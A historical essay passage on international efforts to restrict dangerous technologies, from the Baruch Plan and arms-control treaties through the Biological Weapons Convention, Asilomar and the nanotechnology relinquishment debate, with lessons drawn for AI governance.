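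The consultants gave the Authority no army to defend its plants. If a country seized a plant on its territory, everyone would know what it intended. To keep a balance, the Authority would also have spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so the others would have facilities of their own and would not start far behind. The plan was meant to make breakout obvious and give other states time to respond, though it could not make breakout impossible. Those states would have much less time if the country had seized a plant full of finished plutonium than if it had opened a secret mine.

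On 9 April the Department of State published a correction on denaturing, written by twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer. They wrote that denaturing was useful but could not provide safety by itself. A country would probably need one to three years to build purification plants and process enough fuel for a significant number of bombs, or only months if it already had the plants. Denaturing does not work in practice for plutonium, but uranium with little enough uranium-235 cannot explode until someone enriches it again. Zaidi and Dafoe's claim that denaturing is not technically possible is therefore too strong. The correction weakened the distinction between safe and dangerous work, since the larger private power stations depended on denatured fuel.

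Technical change would have strained the plan in other ways. By the end of the war Britain and the United States controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but Ord points out that low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control all of it in the long run. The consultants expected secret enrichment to be hard to hide, because the Oak Ridge plants were enormous and used huge amounts of power. They warned that this was "not a law of nature", and after the war small Soviet and American teams developed centrifuges that enriched uranium about fifty times as efficiently as earlier methods. The consultants had at least planned for such surprises by giving the Authority its own researchers and telling it to keep redrawing the line between safe and dangerous.

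### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report, and he changed its plan before presenting it to the United Nations commission on 14 June 1946.

He added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for any country that broke the rules, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted to abolish the veto in atomic matters so that the Soviet Union could not block punishment in the Security Council. He left mining and refining to private companies, which blurred the simple rule that any mine outside the Authority's control was a danger signal.

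The veto dominated the argument that followed, although Acheson and others thought it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty and began building bombs, the other countries could threaten war whatever the Security Council decided, and a vote would not help them if they were unwilling to. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

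Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko made a very different proposal. Countries would first agree never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy their existing bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. The Security Council would keep its veto and supervise a committee to check that states complied. The United States was the only country with bombs, so it would have had to give them up before it knew whether the checks worked.

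Baruch's plan asked the Soviet Union to take a similar risk. It would have begun with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States could keep its bombs and go on making more until the final stage. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue.

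In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Everyone understood the abstentions as a veto, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. According to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress (Wu 1972), the negotiators admitted in May 1948 that they had reached a stalemate, and they suspended the talks in November 1949.

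Some Americans proposed force instead. The military analyst George Eliot argued in 1949 that the United States should threaten to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan, and several generals also favoured striking before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Even Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and pacifist, urged the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe think the US government held back partly because the public was tired of war and officials were sure they had plenty of time. Officials also knew very little about the Soviet programme. This is a common problem with preemptive action, because a state may not learn how close its rival is to a weapon until it is too late to strike.

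The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, so the forecasts by Bush, Conant and the Franck committee had been nearly right. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had written a year earlier that Soviet industry could not come close to matching that project.

### Why the plan failed

The order of steps was an obstacle because neither side trusted the other enough to disclose or disarm first. They were already quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the discovery of Soviet atomic spies added to American suspicion. A fairer timetable might have reduced the risk of going first but could not have removed it, because only one side had bombs and so no exchange of concessions could be equal.

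Inspection was a further problem. To reassure the Americans, inspectors would have needed wide access to Soviet territory, but they could also have learned where the Soviet atomic plants were, and an enemy could have used that information to bomb them. Stalin also opposed letting foreign missions work inside the country. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given the Americans enough information without appearing to threaten the survival of the Soviet state. Both countries would have had to give up sovereignty over mines and factories to the Authority, but this was much more frightening to the Soviet Union, which expected the United States and its allies to dominate the new body.

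Secrecy made the politics harder within the United States. Many Americans believed that the bomb depended on one "atomic secret" and that sharing it would hand the weapon to the Soviet Union. Scientists explained repeatedly that the basic physics was public and the hard part was industrial, but with little effect. Secrecy also failed to protect the real secrets, some of which Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team, passed to the Soviet Union. The Soviet secret police also printed 30,000 copies of a translated American government account of how the project had worked.

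These obstacles mattered less than the fact that neither government wanted to give up the bomb. Stalin was determined to have one. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not either. American officials wanted the bomb because they had brought most of their troops home and could not otherwise defend Western Europe. By the middle of 1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Americans were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and the Soviets had similar motives.

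This explanation seems the strongest, because it would have been enough to sink the plan even if Baruch had kept the veto and offered a better timetable. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly conclude that only very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military strength on both sides, could have produced an agreement. The failure is therefore poor evidence about the Acheson–Lilienthal design itself. No country tried international ownership of uranium, so nobody learned whether an unauthorised mine would have given a clear enough warning or whether other states would have acted on it.

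### The lessons for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe studied these events for guidance on later technologies, including AI. Their most encouraging finding is that a frightening new technology can make governments consider radical ideas, even giving up a monopoly. But the supporters of such an idea may have very different motives. Baruch and his advisers backed international control only as long as it required no substantial sacrifice from the United States, and they dropped it when the Soviet Union rejected their terms. Zaidi and Dafoe still think that a proposal may need such hard-headed supporters to become policy.

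They also warn that negotiations can reveal military information, offend allies and raise public hopes that leaders then disappoint. They found little sign of a grand strategy in Washington. Truman appointed Baruch largely to please Congress, and scientists who might have examined the plan for international control spent much of 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from a single case and that they had far better sources on American decisions than on Soviet ones.

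Zaidi and Dafoe listed many ways in which AI differs from nuclear technology. Governments funded and controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies lead in AI and already earn money from it. Everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima, but the dangers of AI may be harder to picture before they occur. A country also gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can be sure of striking back after an attack, whereas they saw no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful.

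Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many people have proposed an international agency for AI modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants. Most of the analyses she reviewed stress that model's weaknesses, especially the difficulty of monitoring software that spreads easily and changes quickly. Hatz still defends the comparison because, in her view, it gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry between states, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss and shows what to avoid. For example, one work uses the Baruch Plan as a warning that rivals will reject an agreement that appears to lock in one country's lead.

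Her defence is convincing up to a point, but history is useful only for suggesting which questions to ask. Researchers who conclude that a nuclear policy would fail for AI have to know how AI works, which they cannot learn from the events of 1946. Ord draws a more specific lesson from Soviet spying. Important ideas leaked despite the wartime bomb laboratory's security, so he argues that AI developers should not put off safety research in the hope that secrecy will give them a long lead at the end.

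The closest modern parallel to the consultants' plan is the idea of controlling the advanced chips used to train AI. Like uranium in 1946, these chips are physical goods from a few suppliers, and a proposed agreement on superintelligence would also subject them to monitoring. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. And anyone who obtains a trained model's file can copy it, which is impossible with stolen plutonium.

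## Treaties and a research pause made ahead of harm, 1959–1977

The Baruch Plan talks failed over a weapon that one side had and the other was determined to get. From 1959 governments tried something easier and agreed to keep weapons out of places where nobody had yet put any. In the 1970s they also banned biological weapons and hostile changes to the environment, and a group of biologists paused some of their own experiments.

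### Antarctica, space and the seabed

Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. It reserves the area south of 60 degrees south for peaceful purposes. States may not build military bases there, hold manoeuvres, test weapons of any kind, set off nuclear explosions, even peaceful ones, or dump radioactive waste. Soldiers and military equipment may still support research, and states keep their rights on the high seas, so warships can sail through. The treaty did not require any country to give up a territorial claim, but nothing a country did while the treaty was in force could strengthen one, so countries had less reason to send troops.

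The treaty's verification rules are unusually strong. The original signatories, and later members that do substantial research in Antarctica, can appoint observers who may go anywhere on the continent at any time, enter every station, and inspect ships and aircraft at the points where they load or unload. Each country must also announce its expeditions, stations and military personnel in advance. Soviet leaders had refused to let foreign inspectors move freely within the Soviet Union, but they had very little to hide in Antarctica.

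In 1960 President Eisenhower proposed applying the same principles to space. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, the Soviet Union at first wanted the United States to give up its foreign missile bases in exchange. It dropped this demand after the two countries agreed to limit nuclear tests in 1963, and they signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967. The treaty bans states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space. It also bans military bases, military manoeuvres and tests of any weapon on the Moon and other celestial bodies.

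The treaty allows military satellites and conventional weapons in orbit, and the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes that nuclear missiles may still pass through space on the way to their targets. In the 1960s the Soviet Union tested a missile that entered orbit and came down before completing a full circuit. The American government decided that the tests did not break the treaty, because they involved neither a full orbit nor a nuclear warhead.

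Countries may visit one another's stations on the Moon if they give notice, but they have no right to inspect anything in orbit. American officials decided in 1963 that their tracking systems could detect launches and orbiting devices well enough. However, tracking a satellite does not necessarily reveal what is inside it. This became a practical problem in 2024, when the United States accused Russia of developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. Russia denied it and vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

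Restricting military use of the seabed was harder, because countries were already using it. The Soviet Union proposed banning all military uses, including the listening devices that the United States had fixed to the ocean floor to track submarines. The Americans considered these devices essential and wanted to ban only weapons of mass destruction. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, President Nixon hoped to "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start".

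The final Seabed Treaty of 1971 mostly followed the American version. States may not fix nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction to the ocean floor more than twelve miles from the coast, or build structures there specifically for storing, testing or launching them. A coastal state may still do so inside its own twelve-mile zone. The treaty does not cover conventional weapons or missiles carried by submarines.

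Any party may observe other parties' activities on the seabed beyond the zone, as long as it does not interfere. If it still has doubts, it consults the country responsible, and then the parties arrange further checks, which may include an inspection. As a last resort, it can go to the Security Council. The American negotiators thought this would be enough. According to FAS, they argued that a launching site would be large and hard to build in secret, and that nobody would break the treaty for one or two weapons.

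All three treaties required the great powers to give up very little. Submarines can hide missiles better than fixed sites on the seabed can, and the United States said in 1963 that it had no plans to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The treaties still helped reassure each side about its rival's plans, but the long period of apparent compliance that followed is weak evidence that they would restrain a country that wanted to break them.

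### Rainmaking over Laos and the 1977 convention

From March 1967 to July 1972 American aircraft seeded clouds over Laos and parts of its neighbours. Crews dropped burning cartridges of silver iodide or lead iodide into the rising air inside a cloud, which made very cold water droplets freeze. The freezing released heat, so the air rose faster, drew in more moisture and eventually produced a shower. The United States aimed to lengthen the rainy season and muddy the dirt roads of the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route to the south.

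Lieutenant Colonel Ed Soyster described the programme to a closed U.S. Senate hearing in March 1974. Crews had flown 2,602 missions and used 47,409 cartridges, at a cost of about $3.6 million a year. Intelligence analysts estimated that the flights had increased rainfall by up to 30% in limited areas, but there were too few weather stations to measure the increase.

Soyster also reported that sensors in eastern Laos had detected more than 9,000 enemy movements a week at the start of April 1971 and fewer than 900 by the end of June. But the monsoon arrives in those months even without seeding. Two of the sharpest weekly drops came in June, one during a typhoon and the other during the heaviest seeding. The meteorologist Thomas Malone had told the same subcommittee that secrecy might be protecting exaggerated claims, as had often happened with civilian rainmaking.

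The government had also misled Congress to keep the program secret. In April 1972, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told senators that the United States had never tried to control the weather over North Vietnam, according to Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War*. But Soyster's figures included 1,115 cartridges used there in 1967 and 1968.

In 1973 the Senate called for a treaty against environmental weapons, and officials began to argue over what it should cover. The State Department wanted to include rainmaking and fog. The Pentagon wanted to ban only techniques with long-lasting, widespread or severe effects, and expected this wording to leave small-scale rainmaking legal. In August 1974 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Nixon in *Possible International Restraints on Environmental Warfare* that the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have preferred no treaty but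 could accept the Pentagon's version because it would not seriously harm the armed forces.

After Nixon resigned, Kissinger sent President Ford a second memorandum under the same title. He warned that critics might accuse the government of banning everything except "the things we know how to do and have done". He still recommended the Pentagon's version as the starting point for talks, partly because other countries might not be able to detect small-scale rainmaking. He did not think the military case for keeping rainmaking was very strong.

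The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), which states began signing in May 1977, kept the Pentagon's three adjectives. The parties agree not to manipulate natural processes for hostile purposes if this damages another party and has "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. The effects need to meet only one of these three criteria. In an accompanying understanding, the negotiators defined "widespread" as several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" as months, or about a season. The ICRC (2026) explains that "severe" means serious disruption or harm to people's lives, the economy, natural resources or other assets.

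These definitions may have covered more than the Pentagon intended. Soyster told the Senate that continuous seeding in ideal conditions might affect an area twenty miles across, or about 800 square kilometres, which would count as widespread. The negotiators also listed changes in clouds and rainfall among the effects that would break the treaty if a state caused them for hostile purposes.

ENMOD bans the use of these techniques but not research on them, although an earlier Soviet draft would have banned development too. The treaty has no inspectors. A party that suspects a breach can ask for a committee of experts to examine the facts, or complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any action.

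There is little sign that ENMOD stopped any government from doing something it wanted to do. In *A Sleeping Giant* (2024), the legal researcher Joanna Jarose found from American documents that officials in the United States, one of the treaty's two main sponsors, had decided before the negotiations that weather weapons had limited military use and would be no great loss. Many lawyers have since dismissed the treaty as a ban on science fiction.

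Jarose argues that ENMOD has been read too narrowly, and that it also covers simple methods such as burning forests or diverting rivers when the damage is intended and large enough. The parties accepted part of this reading in 1992, when they agreed that the treaty forbids the hostile use of herbicides that upset a region's ecological balance. American forces had already sprayed herbicides over much of South Vietnam. In 1991, Iraq deliberately set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. Argentina called this a clear example of what ENMOD prohibits, but Iraq had never joined the treaty. If Jarose is right, the treaty's main value may be that it restrains old methods its sponsors had hardly thought about.

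### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet breach

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned germ warfare but not preparing for it. In 1969 Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. His advisers thought such weapons were unreliable, and the United States could already retaliate with nuclear ones. It also had an interest in stopping poorer countries from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

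The Biological Weapons Convention, which states began signing in 1972, bans developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological weapons. It covers any germ or toxin of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful or protective justification. Because the rule depends on purpose, it also applies to organisms that nobody had discovered or made in 1972. The 1899 ban, by contrast, covered only gas shells, and German troops got round its wording by releasing gas from cylinders.

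However, a rule about purpose is very hard to check. The same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb, and a country may keep dangerous germs to test its defences. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and the United States doubted that they would work. The parties settled for consulting one another and complaining to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Chemical Weapons Convention, concluded twenty years later, does have verification mechanisms, as EU Nonproliferation eLearning's *Historical overview of international humanitarian law and weapons rules* points out.

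The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, broke the treaty. In the early 1970s its leaders set up Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and medicines. At its height the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war and engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics.

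In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak from the plant and accused them in 1980, but other governments had no right to enter the plant, and some American scientists found the meat story plausible. Western intelligence agencies learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

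The Biological Weapons Convention provides the best available evidence on bans without verification, and that evidence counts strongly against them. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but hid a huge programme for almost two decades and faced hardly any consequences. South Africa also joined in 1975 and ran a smaller secret programme in the 1980s. The Soviet case also shows that mutual promises are fragile when one side suspects the other of cheating. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections of American sites by Soviet scientists might have made that harder to believe.

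It is less certain that inspectors would have caught the Soviet Union. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, after Pasechnik had told them what to look for. Their hosts obstructed them, but they saw equipment that made little sense in a vaccine programme. This suggests inspections can help when somebody already knows where to go. Governments spent six years negotiating a system of declarations and visits for the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats, and the convention still has no inspectors.

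Some parties did comply with the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States destroyed its stockpile, and most countries have apparently never tried to build biological weapons, though most of them had little wish to. The Soviet Union did want them, and the convention, which gave nobody a way to check compliance, did not stop it from building them.

### The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA

While Soviet scientists were preparing to use the new genetics for weapons, biologists elsewhere had begun to worry about accidents. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The virus caused tumours in laboratory rodents, and colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco,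 had found a much easier way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, so many laboratories would soon be able to do it.

The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The second would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a cell. The signatories advised caution, but not a halt, in work with other animal DNA. They admitted that nobody had demonstrated the risks that worried them. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways of containing them.

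As far as anyone knows, biologists kept to the pause. Leo Szilard had asked for something similar in 1939 and failed, but Berg had the backing of the National Academy, and his co-signatories included leading researchers who were giving up experiments of their own. There was also no war coming, and biologists had to give up much less than Szilard had asked for, because they could publish freely and continue most of their work, and everyone expected the pause to be short.

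About 140 researchers met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 1975 to decide how to resume the paused research. The biologist Sydney Brenner warned that accidents in this field are "self-replicating and could also be contagious" (quoted in Matthew Cobb, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, 2025). Others thought the danger imaginary. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed Berg's letter, now wanted everyone to get on with the work, and heckled that they could not even measure the risks.

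The participants agreed to match precautions to a rough estimate of the danger, so they did not need exact measurements. Physical containment used filtered air, sealed cabinets and strict working habits to keep organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment used bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside, and DNA carriers that could not easily spread to other bacteria. Experiments that looked more dangerous needed stronger barriers, and a good barrier of one kind could partly make up for a weaker one of the other. The participants also agreed to keep deferring a few experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous germs.

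The National Institutes of Health, which funds most American biomedical research, turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one, and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, no more than one bacterium in a hundred million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. Work with random pieces of monkey or human DNA required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, because they were more likely to contain a virus that infects people. P1 and EK1 were enough for copying DNA between bacteria that already exchanged genes in nature.

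The guidelines banned the most worrying experiments outright. Laboratories that broke them could lose their federal grants, but private companies followed them voluntarily.

The rules soon became looser. In 1977 a group of experts concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic, even by accident. Government scientists then tested the original fear directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving them to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The National Institutes of Health relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and several times after that, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

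### The argument over Asilomar

This sequence is the best defence of Asilomar. Biologists delayed the work they feared most for a few months, restarted it behind barriers and removed the barriers as they learned. This is close to what Collingridge recommended a few years later, because the rules were easy to correct and each revision rested on better evidence. Industry later made insulin and many other drugs with engineered microbes. The early rules may well have been too strict, but that mistake wasted time and money, while an escaped germ might have been impossible to recall.

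Critics of the Asilomar meeting accept that its participants cared about safety but object that scientists decided which dangers counted. Inf'OGM (2025), a French campaign site, quotes the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer, who objected in 1975 that the meeting did not explicitly consider the wider social and ethical effects of engineering living things, eventually including people. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) describes an editorial in which Shobita Parthasarathy argues that the meeting's narrow focus reinforced the idea that only scientific experts should guide the rules.

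Self-interest also shaped the outcome. According to Cobb, the participants eventually accepted rules because they feared the federal government would impose harsher ones. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly applied for a patent on a key technique. If the application had become public, the scientists' restraint might have looked like a way of getting rich. People outside the field would have wanted to know about it before trusting the scientists to regulate themselves, although it does not show that the safety rules were wrong.

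The most serious omission at Asilomar was biological weapons, which participants did not discuss because they assumed that the Biological Weapons Convention had dealt with them. Yet Cobb writes that members of the friendly Soviet delegation were involved in their country's secret weapons programme. Containment rules guard against careless scientists, not those who want to make a germ more dangerous. Discussing weapons at Asilomar would hardly have stopped the Soviet programme, but it might have made other biologists less confident that the treaty had solved the problem.

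People outside the profession could handle the technical questions. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month halt, later extended, on the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a board of residents, none of them molecular biologists, who heard evidence from both sides and recommended letting the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards. The delay was modest, and nearby residents consented to the rules.

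Asilomar nevertheless became the usual example of scientists acting responsibly. It inspired later guidelines for nanotechnology, and biologists referred back to it when they debated pauses on virus experiments and mirror life. In *Taking responsibility* (*Science*, 2025), Benjamin Hurlbut argues that this tradition of self-regulation protected scientists' independence in the short run but eventually made the public distrust them.

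About 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* lists social scientists, regulators, artists and entrepreneurs among them, and this time the organisers put biological weapons on the agenda. The wider group found agreement much harder. The original participants had a single question that they could settle by vote, but the 2025 group could not agree on a joint position for each of its five themes. They instead published 27 separate appeals, each of which needed support from only about a tenth of the attendees.

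The technology has also spread far beyond the laboratories that Berg could reach with a letter. Michigan Public (2025) reported during the meeting that the tools were now so cheap and widespread that another Asilomar was hard to imagine. Cobb thinks people should argue about a technology before it is commercialised, because large financial interests make it very hard to restrict afterwards. By that standard, Berg and his colleagues acted only just in time, since their universities had already applied for patents.

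## Nanotechnology and the debate over giving up research, 1986–2006

The biologists at Asilomar made rules for organisms they had just learned to alter. The next big argument over giving up research was about the molecular assembler, a machine that nobody had built and some leading chemists thought impossible.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described a machine he called an assembler. It would be smaller than a bacterium and would build objects by moving molecules into position and bonding them together, following instructions from a tiny computer. With the right program and enough raw material, it could make almost anything, including another assembler. Drexler hoped that assemblers would make goods cheap, heal the environment and repair human cells.

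Assemblers that copied themselves could multiply very quickly. In a calculation quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), Drexler imagined an assembler made of a billion atoms that could place a million atoms a second. It would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium, and alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. Because the copies would also copy themselves, the population would double every 1,000 seconds and reach nearly 69 billion in the same ten hours.

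The doubling would stop when the machines ran out of material or energy. A replicator, Drexler's word for anything that copies itself, would therefore be fairly harmless if it needed a bottle of special chemicals. He feared replicators that could live on ordinary organic matter and spread like pollen, and warned that they might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this danger "gray goo".

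### Drexler's plan

Drexler thought engineers could easily avoid accidents, because a computer-controlled machine usually breaks when its instructions change at random and so would not evolve. Theft and deliberate misuse worried him more. He expected somebody to build an assembler sooner or later, and wanted the world's democracies to do it first, with enough of a lead to be careful.

They would then share the benefits without handing out the dangerous machine. "Limited assemblers" would make only the products their builders had chosen, such as houses or computers, and would copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all. Scientists who needed a freely programmable assembler would use one inside a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb. Its working space would be no wider than a human hair, and any attempt to break in would set off a charge that burned everything inside. Researchers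 could safely test even destructive replicators there. Once a useful invention had passed a public safety review, limited assemblers could make it outside the laboratory.

Although the sealed laboratories kept machines in, they let out information, which could include a tested design for a destructive replicator. Anyone who later obtained an unrestricted assembler could build the replicator.

Drexler regarded these measures as ways to buy time. For lasting safety he proposed "active shields", tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. He pointed out that living things have defended themselves against viruses and bacteria for a billion years. The defenders would also have a head start, and if automated engineers worked a million times as fast as people, a one-year lead would equal a million years of human engineering. But unlike a species,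 which can survive the failure of many individuals' immune systems, the biosphere might not survive one bad failure of its shield.

Drexler considered several ways of stopping the research and rejected them all. If careful scientists gave it up, others would carry on. If one country banned it, a more repressive country might take the lead. A worldwide ban with inspections looked more promising, but ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, most of them useful, so negotiators would have no obvious place to draw the line. Inspectors would also have to find microscopic machines that could be in any laboratory. A single power could try to suppress the research by force, but it would have to conquer and occupy countries with nuclear weapons, and nobody could be sure that it would then restrain itself. Drexler still wanted activists to press for "selective" delay, to hold back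 particular threats until the defences were ready.

Drexler's doubt about whether a conqueror would restrain itself also applies to his own plan. He expected the leading democracies to gain an overwhelming military advantage and thought they would probably use it to stop rivals from catching up. He wanted them to reassure other countries by working openly, leaving governments in control of their own territory and inviting the Soviet Union to take part. Yet he wrote that a lag of a single day could be fatal, and a rival that believed this would have a strong reason to strike early. Drexler founded the Foresight Institute in the late 1980s to prepare society for nanotechnology, and the institute later revived his idea as "multipolar active shields" in *Defend Against Physical Threats*.

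### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, enjoyed *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, but physicists then convinced him that nanotechnology might not work. In 1999 another physicist told him that circuits made from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread the book and found some of its safeguards naive. He set out his alternative in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay for Wired in 2000.

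Joy argued that the dangerous technologies of the new century would be much harder to control than nuclear weapons. Building a bomb required rare materials and secret information, but he thought individuals or small groups could use genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to cause disasters without either, through knowledge alone. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies were developing these technologies for profit, and their products might copy themselves. Joy thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was quite likely to come within 20 years.

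He rejected active shields because a shield powerful enough to destroy replicators might malfunction and attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He also rejected colonising space as a solution because it would leave most people behind. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic option, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He knew this conflicted with a long tradition of open inquiry, but thought even basic values needed re-examining if they put humanity in danger of extinction.

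Joy's main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale and covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would need new protection for their trade secrets. Scientists would swear an oath like the one doctors take, and would report colleagues who broke the rules even if doing so ended their own careers.

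The biological weapons precedent is weaker than Joy suggested. By 2000 Russia had admitted that the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, and the convention had no inspection system that could serve as a model. The United States had also given up biological weapons while continuing the underlying research, whereas Joy wanted to limit the research itself. He wrote that verification becomes harder as the line between forbidden and permitted work blurs, and that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics have no clear division between military and commercial uses. By his own reasoning, these would be among the hardest technologies to inspect.

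### Giving up less

Joy won some support from the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who also called for a moratorium, according to a paper in the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004). Others were scornful. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) called Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring earlier work on the subject.

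The inventor Ray Kurzweil had helped alert Joy to the dangers and agreed that they were real. But Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, objected to abandoning whole fields of research. He argued that people with cancer would lose treatments and that countries that stopped would damage their economies. Nanotechnology was also the result of many industries making things smaller, so nobody could stop it by ending a single project. Kurzweil predicted that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

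This last argument is strongest for a technology that is already cheap and well understood. Drexler had doubted that even democratic governments could develop assemblers in perfect secrecy, because the work would take too many people too many years. A terrorist group would find it even harder. A ban might therefore delay early research quite well but become much easier to evade once researchers elsewhere had solved the difficult problems.

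Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers would give up only machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment, and perhaps also replicators that carried their own instructions. In a design called the broadcast architecture, each machine would have to receive its instructions from a secure central computer, so people could stop it from copying itself by cutting off the signal.

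He took some comfort from computer viruses, which also copy themselves but do far less harm than the good that computers do. He expected people to work much harder on defences against something deadly. However, programmers learned to stop computer viruses by studying one attack after another, and nobody could count on surviving enough attacks by destructive replicators to learn that way.

Joy and Kurzweil disagreed less than their debate made it seem. Joy never listed the research he wanted to stop, and said that people would first have to agree on what they wanted. Kurzweil named specific research to give up, which gave engineers a rule they could follow.

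### The Foresight guidelines

Kurzweil's narrow rule came from guidelines that Drexler and others had begun drafting at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The Foresight Institute announced the first public version in *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* in June 2000, two months after Joy's essay appeared. Under that version, artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment.

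Engineers could follow this rule by making a replicator depend on a fuel or part that does not occur in nature. To prevent evolution, they could encode its instructions so that any copying error made them unreadable. The Foresight Institute's 2004 version went further and advised manufacturers to use no self-replicating machines. It turned the guidelines into scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments rated themselves from 0 to 5 on each point. Companies that complied would get cheaper insurance.

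The drafters endorsed no treaty. They warned that a ban that was 99.99% effective could leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it, and that strict rules would handicap the countries that obeyed them. Their warning applies even more to voluntary guidelines, which affect only people who choose to follow them. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) accepted that a determined and sophisticated group might still, with considerable difficulty, build a dangerous replicator. The 2006 version therefore combined controls on ordinary developers with monitoring and work on an "immune system". Jacobstein conceded Joy's point that such a system could attack what it was meant to protect, but answered that natural immune systems are useful despite this flaw.

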